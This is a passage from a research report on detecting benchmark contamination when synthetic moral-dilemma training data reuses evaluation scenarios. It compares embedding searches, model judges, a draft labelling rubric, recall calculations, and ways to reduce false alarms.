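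All seven models lowered the score most for a negation, less for a new name and least for a swapped conjunction. That order suits dilemmas, where reversing what happens to a patient matters more than renaming the nurse. But scores also rose with passage length. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost perfect scores to 19-sentence passages that differed only in the middle sentence, so reversing the decisive detail in a long training example might barely change the score.

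The position of the change also affected some models' scores. GPT-4o's average scores were up to 5.3 points lower, and Gemma 4's up to 6.0 points lower, when the altered sentence was in the first half. For the other five models, the difference was about one point at most when the surrounding text was the original. GPT-4o's scores also bunched around the boundaries of the scoring bands in the prompt, so the 0 to 100 scale was much coarser than it looked. Aksoy and colleagues tried several definitions of similarity in the prompt, which changed the size of these effects but not their direction.

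All of these passages were nearly identical, so the experiment doesn't show what score the guard's story would get. It does suggest that a model that judges dilemmas should compare specific facts and choose a label, since a single score can't show which fact changed.

### A draft rubric for dilemmas

The rubric below turns the four-part test from the first section into instructions for a judge. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured how well it works.

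1. Find every dilemma in the training example, including any in the response. Do not answer the questions in either text.
2. For the evaluation item and for each dilemma you found, write one sentence on each of these: the conflict, the stakes, the options, and the detail that makes the choice hard. Leave out names, jobs, places and objects.
3. Compare the sentences point by point and mark each point "same" or "different". Ignore wording, language, style and length.
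4. Choose one label.
   - Light rewording: all four points are the same, and so are the people and setting, apart from minor details.
   - Scenario-level reuse: all four points are the same, but the people or setting differ.
   - Altered detail: only the decisive detail differs.
   - Generic neighbour: the texts share a topic or setting, but the conflict, stakes or options differ.
   - Unrelated: none of the above.
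5. State whether the training example recommends a choice for reasons that would also apply to the evaluation item.

Applied to the invented nurse item, the rubric should give these results.

| | Light rewording | Museum guard | Wrong dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Same | Same: loyalty against a duty to report | Different: honesty to a family against protecting a colleague |
| Stakes | Same | Same: a small private benefit, and trouble if exposed | Different: a patient may have been harmed |
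| Options | Same | Same: report or keep quiet | Different: tell the family or not |
| Decisive detail | Same: every patient gets a full dose | Same: the museum loses nothing | Different: nothing makes the error harmless |
| Label | Light rewording | Scenario-level reuse | Generic neighbour |

The version in which a patient spends the night in pain would get the label "altered detail". The developer can then decide whether to remove that version based on the answer to step 5, which serves much the same purpose as NVIDIA's severity score.

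Only the guard's column is open to reasonable dispute. A nurse who takes strong painkillers might endanger patients on her next shift, while a guard who takes old timber endangers nobody. A judge that took this into account would mark the stakes as different and call the story a generic neighbour. The result depends on how general the sentences in step 2 are. Thousands of stories will match if the sentences describe a colleague who breaks a rule without hurting anyone, but only rewordings will match if they mention drugs on a hospital ward.

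Instructions alone probably can't specify the right level of generality, so the prompt should include a few pairs that people have already labelled, with at least one borderline pair for each label. People can also write the four sentences for each evaluation item in advance, which is feasible for a few hundred items. The judge then only has to summarise the training example, and it compares every example with the same description of the item. This also avoids relying on the judge to choose the item's decisive detail, which is risky because irrelevant details easily sway models' moral judgments.

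## How much leakage do the screens catch, from light rewording to scenario-level reuse?

A screen's recall is the search's recall multiplied by the judge's recall on the retrieved items. If the search retrieves 90% of the leaks and the judge flags 80% of those, the screen catches 72% (0.9 × 0.8). To catch 90% overall with equal recall at both stages, each stage would need to catch about 95%.

Embeddings and model judges probably both catch less leakage as training examples differ more from the evaluation items they reuse, so a single recall figure for a mixed set can be misleading. Suppose a dataset contains 80 light rewordings, of which the screen catches 90%, and 20 cases of scenario-level reuse, of which it catches 20%. The screen catches 76 of the 100 leaks overall, but 16 of the 20 scenario-level cases stay in the training data.

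Recall also depends on whether a developer counts leaked items or leaking examples. Suppose four training examples leak the nurse item, and the screen has a 72% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. It then has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.28⁴) of catching at least one, so the developer will almost certainly learn that the item leaked. But it has only about a 27% chance (0.72⁴) of catching all four.

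### Light rewording and translation

Yang and colleagues ran the standard comparison in 2023, using small embedding models that newer ones have since overtaken. They tested detection of reworded questions and Chinese translations in each of three MMLU subjects. They report only F1, but the number of leaks the embedding searches caught can be calculated from it. A verbatim copy has a cosine similarity of 1, so a search flags all 100 copies, and only false alarms can lower its F1 on copies. On US history, the English-only model scored 0.980 on copies, which means it raised four false alarms. Its score of 0.805 on reworded questions then means it caught 70 of the 100, because 2 × 70 / (2 × 70 + 4 + 30) = 0.805.

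The table gives each F1 score, with the number of leaks caught out of 100 in brackets. The judge had no false alarms, and its counts are approximate.

| Test set | English-only embedding | Multilingual embedding | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, reworded | 0.985 (99) | 0.934 (99) | 0.960 (92) |
| Sociology, reworded | 0.985 (98) | 0.985 (97) | 0.940 (89) |
| US history, reworded | 0.805 (70) | 0.111 (6) | 0.970 (94) |
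| Algebra, in Chinese | 0.179 (10) | 0.939 (100) | 0.990 (98) |
| Sociology, in Chinese | 0.020 (1) | 1 (100) | 0.950 (90) |
| US history, in Chinese | 0 (0) | 0.985 (99) | 0.980 (96) |

On reworded algebra and sociology items, the English-only embedding alone did better than the judge, which rejected several real rewordings. The multilingual embedding also beat the judge on sociology, but did worse on algebra because of about 13 false alarms. Because the clean pairs were random, these scores are weak evidence of how well any of the methods can tell a rewording from a similar but distinct item.

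The judge performed consistently, catching about 89% or more of every set, while each embedding model failed badly on at least one. The multilingual model's result on US history is strange, because it caught 99 of the Chinese translations but only 6 of the English rewordings. Yang and colleagues say only that the model struggles with this subject. Testing the model on algebra and sociology would not have revealed this failure.

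The Chinese results also show how the search can limit what the whole screen catches. With the English-only model and the test's threshold of 0.5, a search would send the judge only 10 of the 100 translated algebra questions, so even a perfect judge could confirm no more than 10.

Translating code had a milder effect. On HumanEval, the same English-only model caught 91 of 100 solutions reworded in Python and 65 of 100 translated into C. CodeLlama's embeddings caught 88 and 30, and the judge caught about 99 and 95.

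These results suggest that a current screen should catch most light rewordings of a dilemma, and most translations if its embedding model is multilingual. NVIDIA's test of its Nemotron pipeline, which used a much stronger judge, also supports this. The embeddings did worst on history, which is a closer comparison than algebra because dilemmas are ordinary prose.

### When only the numbers change

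For items that differ more from the original, recall starts to depend on what counts as a leak. The GSM8K questions about Emil's and Diane's ages are a disputed case. Yang and colleagues worry that a model trained on such pairs tends to memorize the solution and may generalize poorly beyond the pattern.

Suppose a dataset contains 60 rewordings and 40 examples with changed numbers, and a judge flags 57 of the rewordings and none of the others. Its recall is 95% if only rewordings count as leaks and 57% if both kinds do. A published recall figure therefore means little without the rules used to label the examples. The same problem will affect dilemmas whose details have changed.

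### Duplicates further down the list

The best evidence on more distant reuse comes from the search of Olmo 3's training data. Spiesberger and colleagues found a duplicate among the 100 nearest matches for 75.9% of CodeForces problems, and the nearest match was itself a duplicate for 28.4%. A search that kept only the nearest match would therefore have found a duplicate for about 37% of the problems known to have one.

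These percentages are the share of test problems with at least one known duplicate. They don't measure recall, because nobody knows how many of the remaining CodeForces problems have a duplicate further down. The team calls its figures lower bounds, partly because the model judge that confirmed the duplicates missed some of the less obvious ones.

A search can find a duplicate of every test item and still miss most of the duplicates. Every MBPP task had a duplicate among its 100 nearest neighbours in each dataset. But if the team's estimated rate of 4 duplicates per 10,000 examples holds across the 2 million examples in Dolci SFT, each task has about 800 duplicates there, and a search limited to 100 neighbours can return at most an eighth of them.

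Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate. Dilemmas may follow a similar pattern, with stock situations appearing far more often than unusual ones. If so, checking a fixed number of neighbours would work worst for the items that leak most.

### A detector for "semantic" contamination

Mehta (2026), in *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity*, claims a large improvement on leaks that share no wording with the benchmark. The method combines four checks:

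1. whether the trained model finds the test item's least likely tokens suspiciously easy to predict;
2. whether a training example is close to a benchmark item by embedding, belongs to a cluster near the benchmark and has an unusual distribution;
3. whether its reasoning steps resemble those of the benchmark;
4. whether the trained model's accuracy drops when someone rewords the benchmark.

Mehta tested the method on a total of 450 samples from MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. The table compares the method's F1 score with those of Yang and colleagues' decontaminator and a plain embedding search.

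| Type of contamination | Embedding search | Decontaminator | Mehta's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 0.520 | 0.780 | 0.960 |
| Paraphrases | 0.695 | 0.810 | 0.875 |
| "Semantic" | 0.490 | 0.550 | 0.755 |

The "semantic" row tested detectors on new problems that a model wrote on the benchmark's topics, such as similar types of mathematics problem or related programming tasks, rather than on scenario-level reuse. The model did not paraphrase any item. Three machine learning researchers then decided which examples counted as contaminated. Many of these examples would be generic neighbours by the definitions used here. A detector could therefore do well on this test by flagging texts like the wrong-dose story, which a developer of moral training data would want to keep.

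The comparison has other weaknesses. An embedding search can't miss an exact copy, so an F1 of 0.520 on exact copies means nearly two thirds of its flags were false alarms. The search also did worse on exact copies than on paraphrases, which suggests a poorly chosen threshold or an uneven mix of test data. Mehta's breakdown by benchmark gives 0.490 as the best competing score on the "semantic" set, but the decontaminator scored 0.550 on that set, so the reported gain of about 26 points should be about 20.

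It is also unclear what produces the gain, because Mehta doesn't report results with individual checks removed. The second check flags an example only if it meets all three conditions, so it can't catch more leaks than a similarity threshold alone unless it also lowers that threshold. The first and fourth checks need a trained model, so they can't help a developer who is still choosing the data. The paper links to no code, its scenarios are all artificial, and nobody appears to have reproduced the result.

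### Why the museum guard is harder to find than the wrong dose

A rewording of the nurse item has the same setting and conflict, so almost any similarity measure ranks it highly. The museum guard's story shares only the conflict with the nurse item, and the story of the wrong dose shares only the setting. How an embedding ranks these two stories depends on whether it mostly represents setting or conflict.

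In a simplified model, suppose a share λ of the embedding represents the setting and the rest represents the conflict. If *s* is the similarity of two settings and *c* that of two conflicts, the overall cosine similarity is

λ*s* + (1 − λ)*c*

If the guard's story has a setting similarity *s* of 0.1 and a conflict similarity *c* of 0.9 to the nurse item, and the wrong-dose story has 0.9 and 0.1, then at λ = 0.7 the guard's story scores 0.34 and the wrong-dose story 0.66. A threshold of 0.5 flags the wrong-dose story, which is harmless, and misses the guard's story, which is a leak. A threshold of 0.3 flags both, and no threshold flags only the leak. With these similarities, the guard's story scores higher only if λ is below 0.5, meaning that the embedding represents the conflict more than the setting.

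The numbers are invented, and real embeddings don't divide so neatly. The ordering is expected from how embedding models learn to match texts by topic, but nobody has measured it on dilemmas.

If the ordering is right, a judge can still separate the two stories, provided the search keeps enough results to include the guard's. If 3,000 hospital stories in the training data score higher than the guard's, a search that keeps only the nearest 100 won't pass the guard's story to the judge.

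Cosine similarity usually did better than measures of shared words on the synthetic duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues made, including the retold MuSR mysteries. That offers some hope, but those mysteries keep the clues of the originals, so the guard's story is harder to catch.

### What research on similar plots shows

*SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on a closely related problem, narrative similarity, which it defines by abstract patterns of cause and progression rather than by names, settings and objects. Each test case has three short plot summaries from Wikipedia, and a system has to decide which of two candidates is more similar to the first story, called the anchor.

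In an example from the annotator guidelines, Anna loses her purse, and Dan finds it and gives it back. In one candidate, Brian loses his backpack and finds it himself after an hour. In the other, Alex loses a ring while swimming, and Karen recovers it with a magnet and returns it. The ring story is the right answer because someone else returns the lost object, even though a backpack is more like a purse than a ring is.

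Teams entered two tracks, each with 400 test cases drawn the same way. Systems in one track could read the stories together, as a model judge does, while those in the other had to embed each story separately, as an embedding search does.

| System | Track | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Both | 50.00% |
| Word overlap | Together | 56.25% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model | Separate | 58.50% |
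| story-emb, an embedding model for narratives | Separate | 63.25% |
| e5, a general embedding model | Separate | 66.75% |
| GPT-4o-mini with a simple prompt | Together | 67.00% |
| Best embedding system | Separate | 72.00% |
| Best system reading stories together | Together | 78.00% |

The small embedding model did little better than word overlap, and even the best embedding system put the wrong story closer in 28% of cases. If that error rate held in a training set with one reused scenario and 1,000 stories as confusing as the competition's wrong answers, about 280 of those stories would on average rank above the reused scenario. A search for the nearest 100 would often miss it.

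That calculation is pessimistic, because Hatzel and colleagues chose hard cases. They kept only those on which two language models disagreed, after a pilot in which models solved unfiltered cases very well. The wrong answers were also usually more similar to the anchor than 98% or 99% of the available stories. Hatzel and colleagues relied on story-emb to choose the candidates, which puts that model at a disadvantage.

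Some of the apparent errors may come from wrong labels. Agreement between annotators was only 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Hatzel and colleagues estimate from the pattern of disagreement that a single annotator picks the right story 78% of the time, about as often as the best system. They estimate that the final labels are at most 89% accurate. People labeling scenario-level reuse in dilemmas may disagree about as much, which would limit how precisely anyone could measure a screen's recall.

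The competition also didn't test the ordering at issue. The organisers selected candidates by taking each story's story-emb similarity to the anchor and subtracting a penalty based on e5, so that stories with merely similar wording would rank lower. This makes a match with different details more likely, but it also removes many of the distractors that share the anchor's setting, and a test for dilemmas would need those.

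A further analysis suggests that the systems partly recognised genre. Hatzel and colleagues checked whether a story's five nearest neighbours in each team's embeddings tended to share its genre. Systems that did better on plot similarity also did better on genre (correlation 0.67). This could be because stories in a genre often have similar plots, or because a high score comes partly from recognising a broad kind of story. An embedding that groups all dilemmas about workplace loyalty together would help to find the guard's story, but it would also return many dilemmas with a different conflict.

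### Searching summaries of the conflict

One possible remedy is to remove the setting before computing the embedding. Tran and Dinh (2026), in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 4*, tried a light version of this in the track where systems could read the stories together. They replaced the names of people, places and organisations with labels such as "Character_A", then used embeddings to choose between the candidates. With their best model, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 69.25%, or 11 more correct answers out of 400. With the other three models, it fell by 0.75 to 3.25 percentage points.

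Replacing names wouldn't change the nurse dilemma, which doesn't contain any. The words "nurse", "painkillers" and "patient" tie it to a hospital, and removing them requires a model that can restate the dilemma in general terms.

Tran and Dinh also tested a method closer to this, in which a language model extracted each story's theme, plot and outcome, and embeddings of these were combined with an embedding of the full text. On the development set of 200 cases, the full text alone scored 65%. Weighting all four parts equally lowered the score to 62.5%, while giving half the weight to the full text raised it to 72.5%. But they chose the weights on those same 200 cases, and the system scored 68.75% on the final test. They don't report a final test score for the full text alone in that track, so the real gain is unknown.

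Their results also depended on which model wrote the summaries. For one embedding model, final accuracy was 68.75% with summaries from o3-mini and 62.91% with those from GPT-4o-mini. For another embedding model, GPT-4o-mini's summaries gave the better result.

The strongest evidence for summaries comes from the winning team's paper, *COGNAC at SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Erana, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which compared embeddings of full stories with embeddings of single components, using several embedding models. Embedding only a description of the course of action gave the best result, the winning score of 72%. The runner-up scored 71.25%, three test cases fewer, with the same embedding model and a mathematical correction to the vectors. Hatzel and colleagues mention no summaries in their account of that system. Summarising therefore helped, but a different technique helped about as much.

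More abstract descriptions seem to reduce accuracy. Erana and colleagues also tried describing the stories with Vladimir Propp's narrative functions, a fixed list of plot steps he derived from Russian folk tales. According to Hatzel and colleagues, accuracy reached 63% at most. A short fixed vocabulary probably discards too much of what makes two plots alike.

For dilemmas, a developer could summarise the conflict, stakes, options and decisive detail, then search the summaries instead of the original texts. The invented examples might become:

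| Text | Summary to embed |
|---|---|
| Nurse item | Someone finds that a trusted colleague takes leftover goods from work for a private need. Nobody loses by it. Should he report her or keep quiet? |
| Museum guard | Someone finds that a friend at work takes discarded goods for a private need. Nobody loses by it. Should he report her or keep quiet? |
| Wrong dose | Someone must decide whether to tell a family about a colleague's mistake, which may have caused harm. |

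Now the guard's story almost certainly ranks above the wrong dose. But the examples are favourable, because the same writer produced all three summaries knowing which ones should match. A model that summarises each training example separately might write "steals from her employer" for the guard's friend and leave out that the timber was waste. The search could then miss the match for the opposite reason, because the summary omitted the decisive detail.

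Summarising therefore adds a third stage to the screen, with its own recall. If 90% of summaries preserve the conflict well enough, the search retrieves 90% of those, and the judge confirms 80% of the retrieved leaks, the screen catches 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65% of all leaks. That is an improvement if searching the original texts would find very few of them. But it would catch fewer light rewordings, which a plain search already finds. Running both searches and combining their candidates avoids that loss.

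The results from fiction may not carry over to dilemmas. Course of action was the component that worked best, but a dilemma often has very little action because it stops at the moment of choice. Its content is closer to what the competition calls theme. Annotators said theme contributed to their decision in 98.6% of cases, but their agreement on whether it had mattered was close to chance.

### No measurement on moral dilemmas

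No published study appears to measure how many leaks any screen catches from a set of human-written value dilemmas, whether the items are lightly reworded or only their scenarios are reused. The available figures come from exam questions, mathematics, code, puzzles and the plots of fiction. They are consistent enough to support a cautious inference about light rewording. They also show that scenario-level reuse is hard to detect, but give no usable estimate of recall for it.

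A small experiment could test whether embedding models usually rank generic neighbours above reused scenarios, as expected. For each of 200 evaluation items, people would write one dilemma that moves the conflict to a new setting and another that keeps the setting but changes the conflict. The test would count how often an embedding model places the first dilemma closer to the item than the second, with a margin of error of at most about 7 percentage points. A result well below 50% would confirm the expected order. Repeating the test on summaries would show whether summarising corrects that order.

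## Why do ordinary moral dilemmas set off false alarms?

Most stories that resemble the nurse item were written independently of it. People have long written about conflicts between loyalty and honesty, one life and several, or a promise and a greater need, and they tend to set them in hospitals, offices and families. Two authors who have never read each other can therefore write dilemmas that an embedding model places close together. A model judge can also wrongly flag them as a match if its prompt defines a match loosely.

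*DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) gives indirect evidence of how often moral dilemmas resemble each other without copying. GPT-4 wrote the dataset's 1,360 dilemmas from short seed actions such as "staying at a stable job". To check whether the dilemmas were realistic, the team took 30 posts from a Reddit forum about personal disputes and used embeddings to find the three dilemmas nearest to each post. They rated half of these 90 dilemmas as similar to the post. The similarity probably doesn't come from copying, because the seeds come from a dataset published in 2020 and the posts are from 2024.

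The raters' criteria were much looser than the four-part test for reuse, since a shared background or a shared conflict was enough, but they still agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.526). One post came from a father of two small children whose wife wanted him to give up his fortnightly game of Dungeons & Dragons. Both raters accepted the nearest dilemma, about a video gamer whose new partner feels neglected. Neither accepted the third nearest, about a musician whose music takes time away from his children, although its conflict is arguably closer to the father's.

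### How crowded the themes are

The more generally a conflict is described, the more dilemmas share it. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o name the value behind each option in 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. They then merged the resulting 2,288 distinct values in stages into four broad ones, such as "Security & Stability". The table adds two calculations for each stage, the number of possible conflicts between two different values and the average number of dilemmas per conflict.

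| Values | Possible conflicts | Dilemmas per conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 2,288 | 2,616,328 | 0.002 |
| 175 | 15,225 | 0.4 |
| 33 | 528 | 11 |
| 4 | 6 | 955 |

The averages are slightly too high, because both options in a dilemma can fall under the same broad value. The dilemmas are also spread unevenly, which the averages don't show. In the men's, women's and friendship forums, the typical conflict set security against respect, connection or commitment. In the career forum, it was often security against growth. A judge that describes conflicts this broadly will find hundreds of matches for almost any item.

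Machine-written dilemmas may cluster even more around a few themes. When Chiu and colleagues sorted the values in their dataset by Aristotle's virtues, truthfulness accounted for more than half, even though they had sampled 80 dilemmas from each of 17 topics. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* reports that the dataset had too few dilemmas about authority and purity, so the researchers had to build more from Reddit posts. A generator of training data could easily produce mostly the same themes as GPT-4, and its output would then be concentrated where an evaluation already has the most items.

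Many moral datasets also share a source. Russo collected 22,451 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) takes dilemmas from the same forum and four similar ones. The seeds for DailyDilemmas came from Reddit users, and Chiu and colleagues cite two older datasets, ETHICS and Scruples, as other work that relies on r/AmITheAsshole. Some close matches between such datasets may therefore be real, because both contain a version of the same post. A developer should compare the sources of a matching pair before dismissing it.

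Crowding also affects evaluations with no moral content. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up version of a test of factual knowledge, reports that the original had 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. Removing near-duplicates above a cosine similarity of 0.77 cut the set from 3,095 questions to 2,871. The team then compared the remaining questions by shared words, giving rare words more weight, and removed another 207 after reviewing every pair above 0.4 by hand. The 0.77 threshold was chosen for their embedding model and short factual questions, so it shouldn't be reused for dilemmas. Thinning out an evaluation before screening is still generally a good idea, because ten nearly identical items about hospital loyalty will each flag much the same harmless stories.

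### When the format matches but the question doesn't

Two texts can also match because they follow the same template. Yang and colleagues give an example from MMLU's abstract algebra questions. One question contains two statements about groups of order *p*² and Sylow subgroups, and another contains two statements about groups of order 42. The mathematics differs, but an n-gram check counts the pair as a match because both have the same four answer choices, "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True".

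In tests by Yang and colleagues, the F1 scores of 10-gram matching on verbatim copies imply 16 false alarms among 100 random pairs on algebra, about 45 on US history and none on sociology. If 40% of algebra questions used the true-or-false template, 16% of random pairs would share it (0.4 × 0.4). That template alone could therefore explain the algebra result, though Yang and colleagues don't break the false alarms down.

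These are string-matching errors. Nobody appears to have measured how often a shared format misleads an embedding search of dilemmas, though it plausibly happens often. The prompt for DailyDilemmas asked GPT-4 for exactly three sentences: the background, the reason the situation is a dilemma, and a question starting with "Do", "Does", "Should" or "Would". If a training set and an evaluation both follow this pattern, every pair of items shares a structure, whatever the content. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that embedding distance and two measures of shared words all produced false positives in mathematics and code data, with n-grams matching different problems that shared an opening or a template. The researchers instead removed a question only if its full text appeared inside another.

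A screen can raise more false alarms if the text it searches for includes the template. *MiST* (2026), on training models for cybersecurity, describes a 13-gram filter that searched for benchmark questions, reference answers and, for some tasks, the instruction templates. Such a filter could flag any training example that uses a template of 13 words or more, whatever the question. The team also avoided multiple-choice format in its synthetic data, which removes one source of accidental matches. Similarly, if an evaluation presents dilemmas as three-sentence vignettes, developers could write the training examples as conversations, but this would also make a leaked dilemma harder to find.

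### Can the trolley problem leak?

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it to a track where it will kill one. Suppose this dilemma appears in both a held-out evaluation and the synthetic training data. People can reasonably disagree about whether that is leakage.

Finding a trolley problem in synthetic data wouldn't suggest that the generator had seen the evaluation, because such problems were already public. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) notes that trolley and lifeboat problems are likely to be in models' pretraining data already, and gives this as one reason for using MoralChoice, a dataset of newly written dilemmas, instead. Deleting trolley problems from the synthetic data wouldn't undo that earlier exposure.

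But a held-out evaluation is supposed to show how a model behaves in cases its developer did not train it on, even if those cases are widely known. People on the web argue for both answers to the trolley problem. If the answer in all 300 synthetic examples is to divert the trolley for the same reason, the model may learn a settled verdict that it would not have picked up from the web. OpenAI's experiment with stories about well-behaved and misbehaving AIs suggests that the answers in training examples can change scores on closely related questions. It is unknown whether they would do so for a dilemma as familiar as this one.

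The second argument seems stronger for a developer who wants to interpret a score, but it would also flag many ordinary moral dilemmas. Under the four-part test, a story in which an engineer can divert a flood from a village of five people to a cabin with one is scenario-level reuse of the trolley problem. The same is true of much of what any generator would write about weighing one life against several, so removing all of it would remove that theme from the training data.

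Famous dilemmas are therefore better left out of a held-out evaluation, or at least scored separately. For any that remain, the developer can record which verdict each matching training example supports. Newly written dilemmas avoid the problem only for a while, since MoralChoice is public and later models may train on it.

### What wrong removals cost

Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* that filtering too aggressively makes a model generalise less well, while filtering too little inflates its benchmark scores. They add that no known method gives the best balance, but they don't measure the trade-off.

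A few wrong removals hardly matter in a large general corpus. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) describes a synthetic science corpus of 159.6 million documents, in which an n-gram check produced 190 matches with SQuAD, a reading test. The team inspected all 190 by hand and found only false positives. Deleting them unread would have removed about one document in 840,000. Wrong removals can matter more in a set of synthetic dilemmas, which may have only a few thousand examples, written specifically to teach a model about the values under test. Anthropic's results with a small set of ethical advice suggest that such examples can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

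The loss is also uneven. The filter in *MiST* removed about 3.78% of the candidate training samples. Most of the removed samples were synthetic texts built from MITRE and CVE entries, which are public records of attack techniques and software flaws. Some of their wording overlapped with benchmark questions that cite the same identifiers. The loss in that part of the data is therefore higher than the 3.78% average.

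False alarms on dilemmas could also be most common in the themes that the evaluation tests most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training set has 8,000 clean dilemmas about honesty and 400 about religious tradition, and that the evaluation has 200 items on honesty and four on tradition. If each item wrongly flags 0.1% of the dilemmas on its own theme, and the errors are independent, the screen deletes about 18% of the honesty dilemmas (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰), or roughly 1,450, and 0.4% of the tradition dilemmas, or about two. The model then loses the largest share of its planned training on the theme that the evaluation tests most, and its score may understate what the full dataset would have taught it.

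There are few direct measurements of the harm, and those from other fields are fairly reassuring. In the GSM8K experiment described earlier, a model trained on the part of a synthetic corpus furthest from the test learned about as well as one trained on the nearest part. Spiesberger and colleagues found little or no benefit from training on close non-duplicates. But both experiments measured performance on mathematics, code and puzzles, so they don't show whether a model still handles loyalty dilemmas well after losing a fifth of its examples of them.

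No published study appears to have tested this for values. A developer could test it by training one model on all the data and another without the flagged examples that human readers judged to be clean. Both models would then answer a separate set of dilemmas, not used in the screen, on the same themes. To isolate the effect of the theme, the developer should replace the examples removed from the second model's data with the same number on other themes.

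### Ways to reduce false alarms

The remedies below are mostly proposals. Researchers have used several of them in other settings, but no study appears to compare them on moral dilemmas.

#### Measuring ordinary similarity

A developer needs to know how similar unrelated dilemmas usually are. As proposed in the section on thresholds, the developer can measure this by comparing each evaluation item with dilemmas that people wrote before the evaluation existed. Russo's 22,451 posts are one possible source, but a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would leave only about two of them above the threshold, too few for a reliable estimate.

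Reddit posts also differ in style from synthetic dilemmas, so their similarities to the nurse item would probably be too low. A developer could fix this by having the training-data generator rewrite each post in the style of the training set, without showing it any evaluation items. The baseline should exclude posts that the evaluation drew on.

The same baseline can test the judge. Suppose the judge confirms two matches for the nurse item among 20,000 independent dilemmas. In a training set of 100,000 dilemmas on a similar mix of themes, we would expect about ten matches by coincidence. Finding 12 would not suggest that the generator had copied the item, but finding 60 would. Even coincidental matches might give the model practice on the dilemma, so the baseline is more useful for explaining matches than for deciding which ones to keep.

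#### Scoring a match against an item's usual neighbours

Instead of using the raw similarity *s*, a screen can measure how unusual it is for that item:

*z* = (*s* − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the item's similarities to, say, its 100 nearest neighbours in the independent set. Suppose that for the nurse item μ is 0.62 and σ is 0.04, because there are many stories about hospital staff. With invented similarities for the variants, the scores are:

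| Text | Similarity | *z* |
|---|---|---|
| Light rewording | 0.90 | 7 |
| Wrong dose | 0.66 | 1 |
| Museum guard | 0.34 | −7 |

A cutoff of 3 flags the rewording but not the wrong-dose story, which a fixed threshold of 0.5 would have flagged. The cutoff also helps with unusual items. If the neighbours of a dilemma about a lighthouse keeper average 0.40 with the same spread, a match at 0.60 has a *z* of 5 and gets flagged, although it is less similar to the lighthouse item than the wrong-dose story is to the nurse item.

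But this method doesn't help with the museum guard's story. Embeddings probably represent setting more strongly than conflict, as discussed in the last section, so the guard's story probably falls even further below the cutoff than the harmless hospital stories. The neighbours must also come from the independent set, because if the nurse item leaked 100 times, its nearest neighbours in the training data would all be leaks and none would stand out.

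#### Removing stock framing

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared criteria that people and models had written for grading answers to moral dilemmas. Before embedding each criterion, the researchers replaced its opening verb, and any adverbs before the main content, with the same phrase each time. "Explicitly enumerates the stakeholders affected" became "Does the response consider the stakeholders affected". They kept words such as "not" and "should" because these change the meaning. A judge, GPT-5.4, then labelled the closest pairs "matched", "nearby" or "none".

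For the nurse item, the equivalent would be to remove phrases such as "must decide whether to", which it shares with the wrong-dose story. That would prevent a match based on the way dilemmas usually end, but both stories would still have a hospital, a nurse and an erring colleague, so they would probably stay fairly close. A program that automatically deletes frequent sentences might also delete "No patient goes without", which contains the decisive detail, if the generator uses it often.

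#### Making the judge name the decisive detail

Spiesberger and colleagues prompted their CodeForces judge to strip away any story, state the computational task, and identify the key insight before comparing two problems. The draft rubric for dilemmas works similarly. A stricter version would accept a match only if the judge could quote the decisive detail from both texts.

The judge could then pair "No patient goes without" with "The museum loses nothing by it", so the guard's story would count as a match. The wrong-dose story has no sentence that makes the error harmless, so the judge would have to reject it. This requirement should prevent most matches based only on a shared hospital setting or three-sentence format. It also gives a human reviewer two short quotations to check.

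The judge can't rule out coincidence when two dilemmas match. Someone who has never seen the evaluation could write about a hospital porter who takes home uneaten meals that the kitchen would throw away. The conflict, stakes, options and decisive detail all match the evaluation item about a nurse, so the judge would be right to accept the pair as a match.

#### Labelling or down-weighting instead of deleting

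Yoneda and colleagues checked matches by hand and labelled some as "semantic contamination" and others as "template leakage". With such labels, a developer can delete only the clearest leaks and decide on the rest later. The developer would delete the light rewording of the nurse item, keep the wrong-dose story, and keep the guard's story with a label until someone had reviewed it.

A developer can also train on a flagged example with less weight, by multiplying its contribution to the training loss by a number between 0 and 1. The weight has to depend on how likely each example is to be a leak, because a uniform weight leaves the proportion of leaks unchanged. If 200 of 1,000 flagged examples are leaks, a weight of 0.2 reduces the leaks to the equivalent of 40 examples and the clean ones to 160, so a fifth of the flagged material is still leakage. Even with varying weights, down-weighting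 seems unsafe for light rewordings, since a few duplicates of each item were enough to raise scores in the MuSR experiments.

#### Reporting scores with and without flagged items

Finally, a developer can leave the training data unchanged and calculate the evaluation score twice, once on all the items and once on only those with no flagged training example. If the screen wrongly matched the wrong-dose story to the nurse item, the second score omits that item, but the story stays in the training data.

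Flagged and unflagged items are rarely comparable, because the flagged ones tend to be on common themes. Suppose a model agrees with a human panel on 78% of 150 flagged items and 70% of 350 unflagged ones. The gap could mean leakage, or only that people and models agree more about familiar dilemmas. An earlier model that was not trained on the synthetic data can serve as a baseline. If it scored 73% and 69%, the newer model gained five points on the flagged items and one on the rest. With only 150 flagged items, the 78% alone has a margin of error of nearly seven points, so the four-point difference between the gains would not be strong evidence of leakage.

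Similar gains on both groups would not be strong evidence against it either, because in the MuSR experiments, training on rewritten mysteries raised accuracy as much on mysteries without a duplicate in the training data as on those with one.

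## What does screening cost on a whole training corpus?

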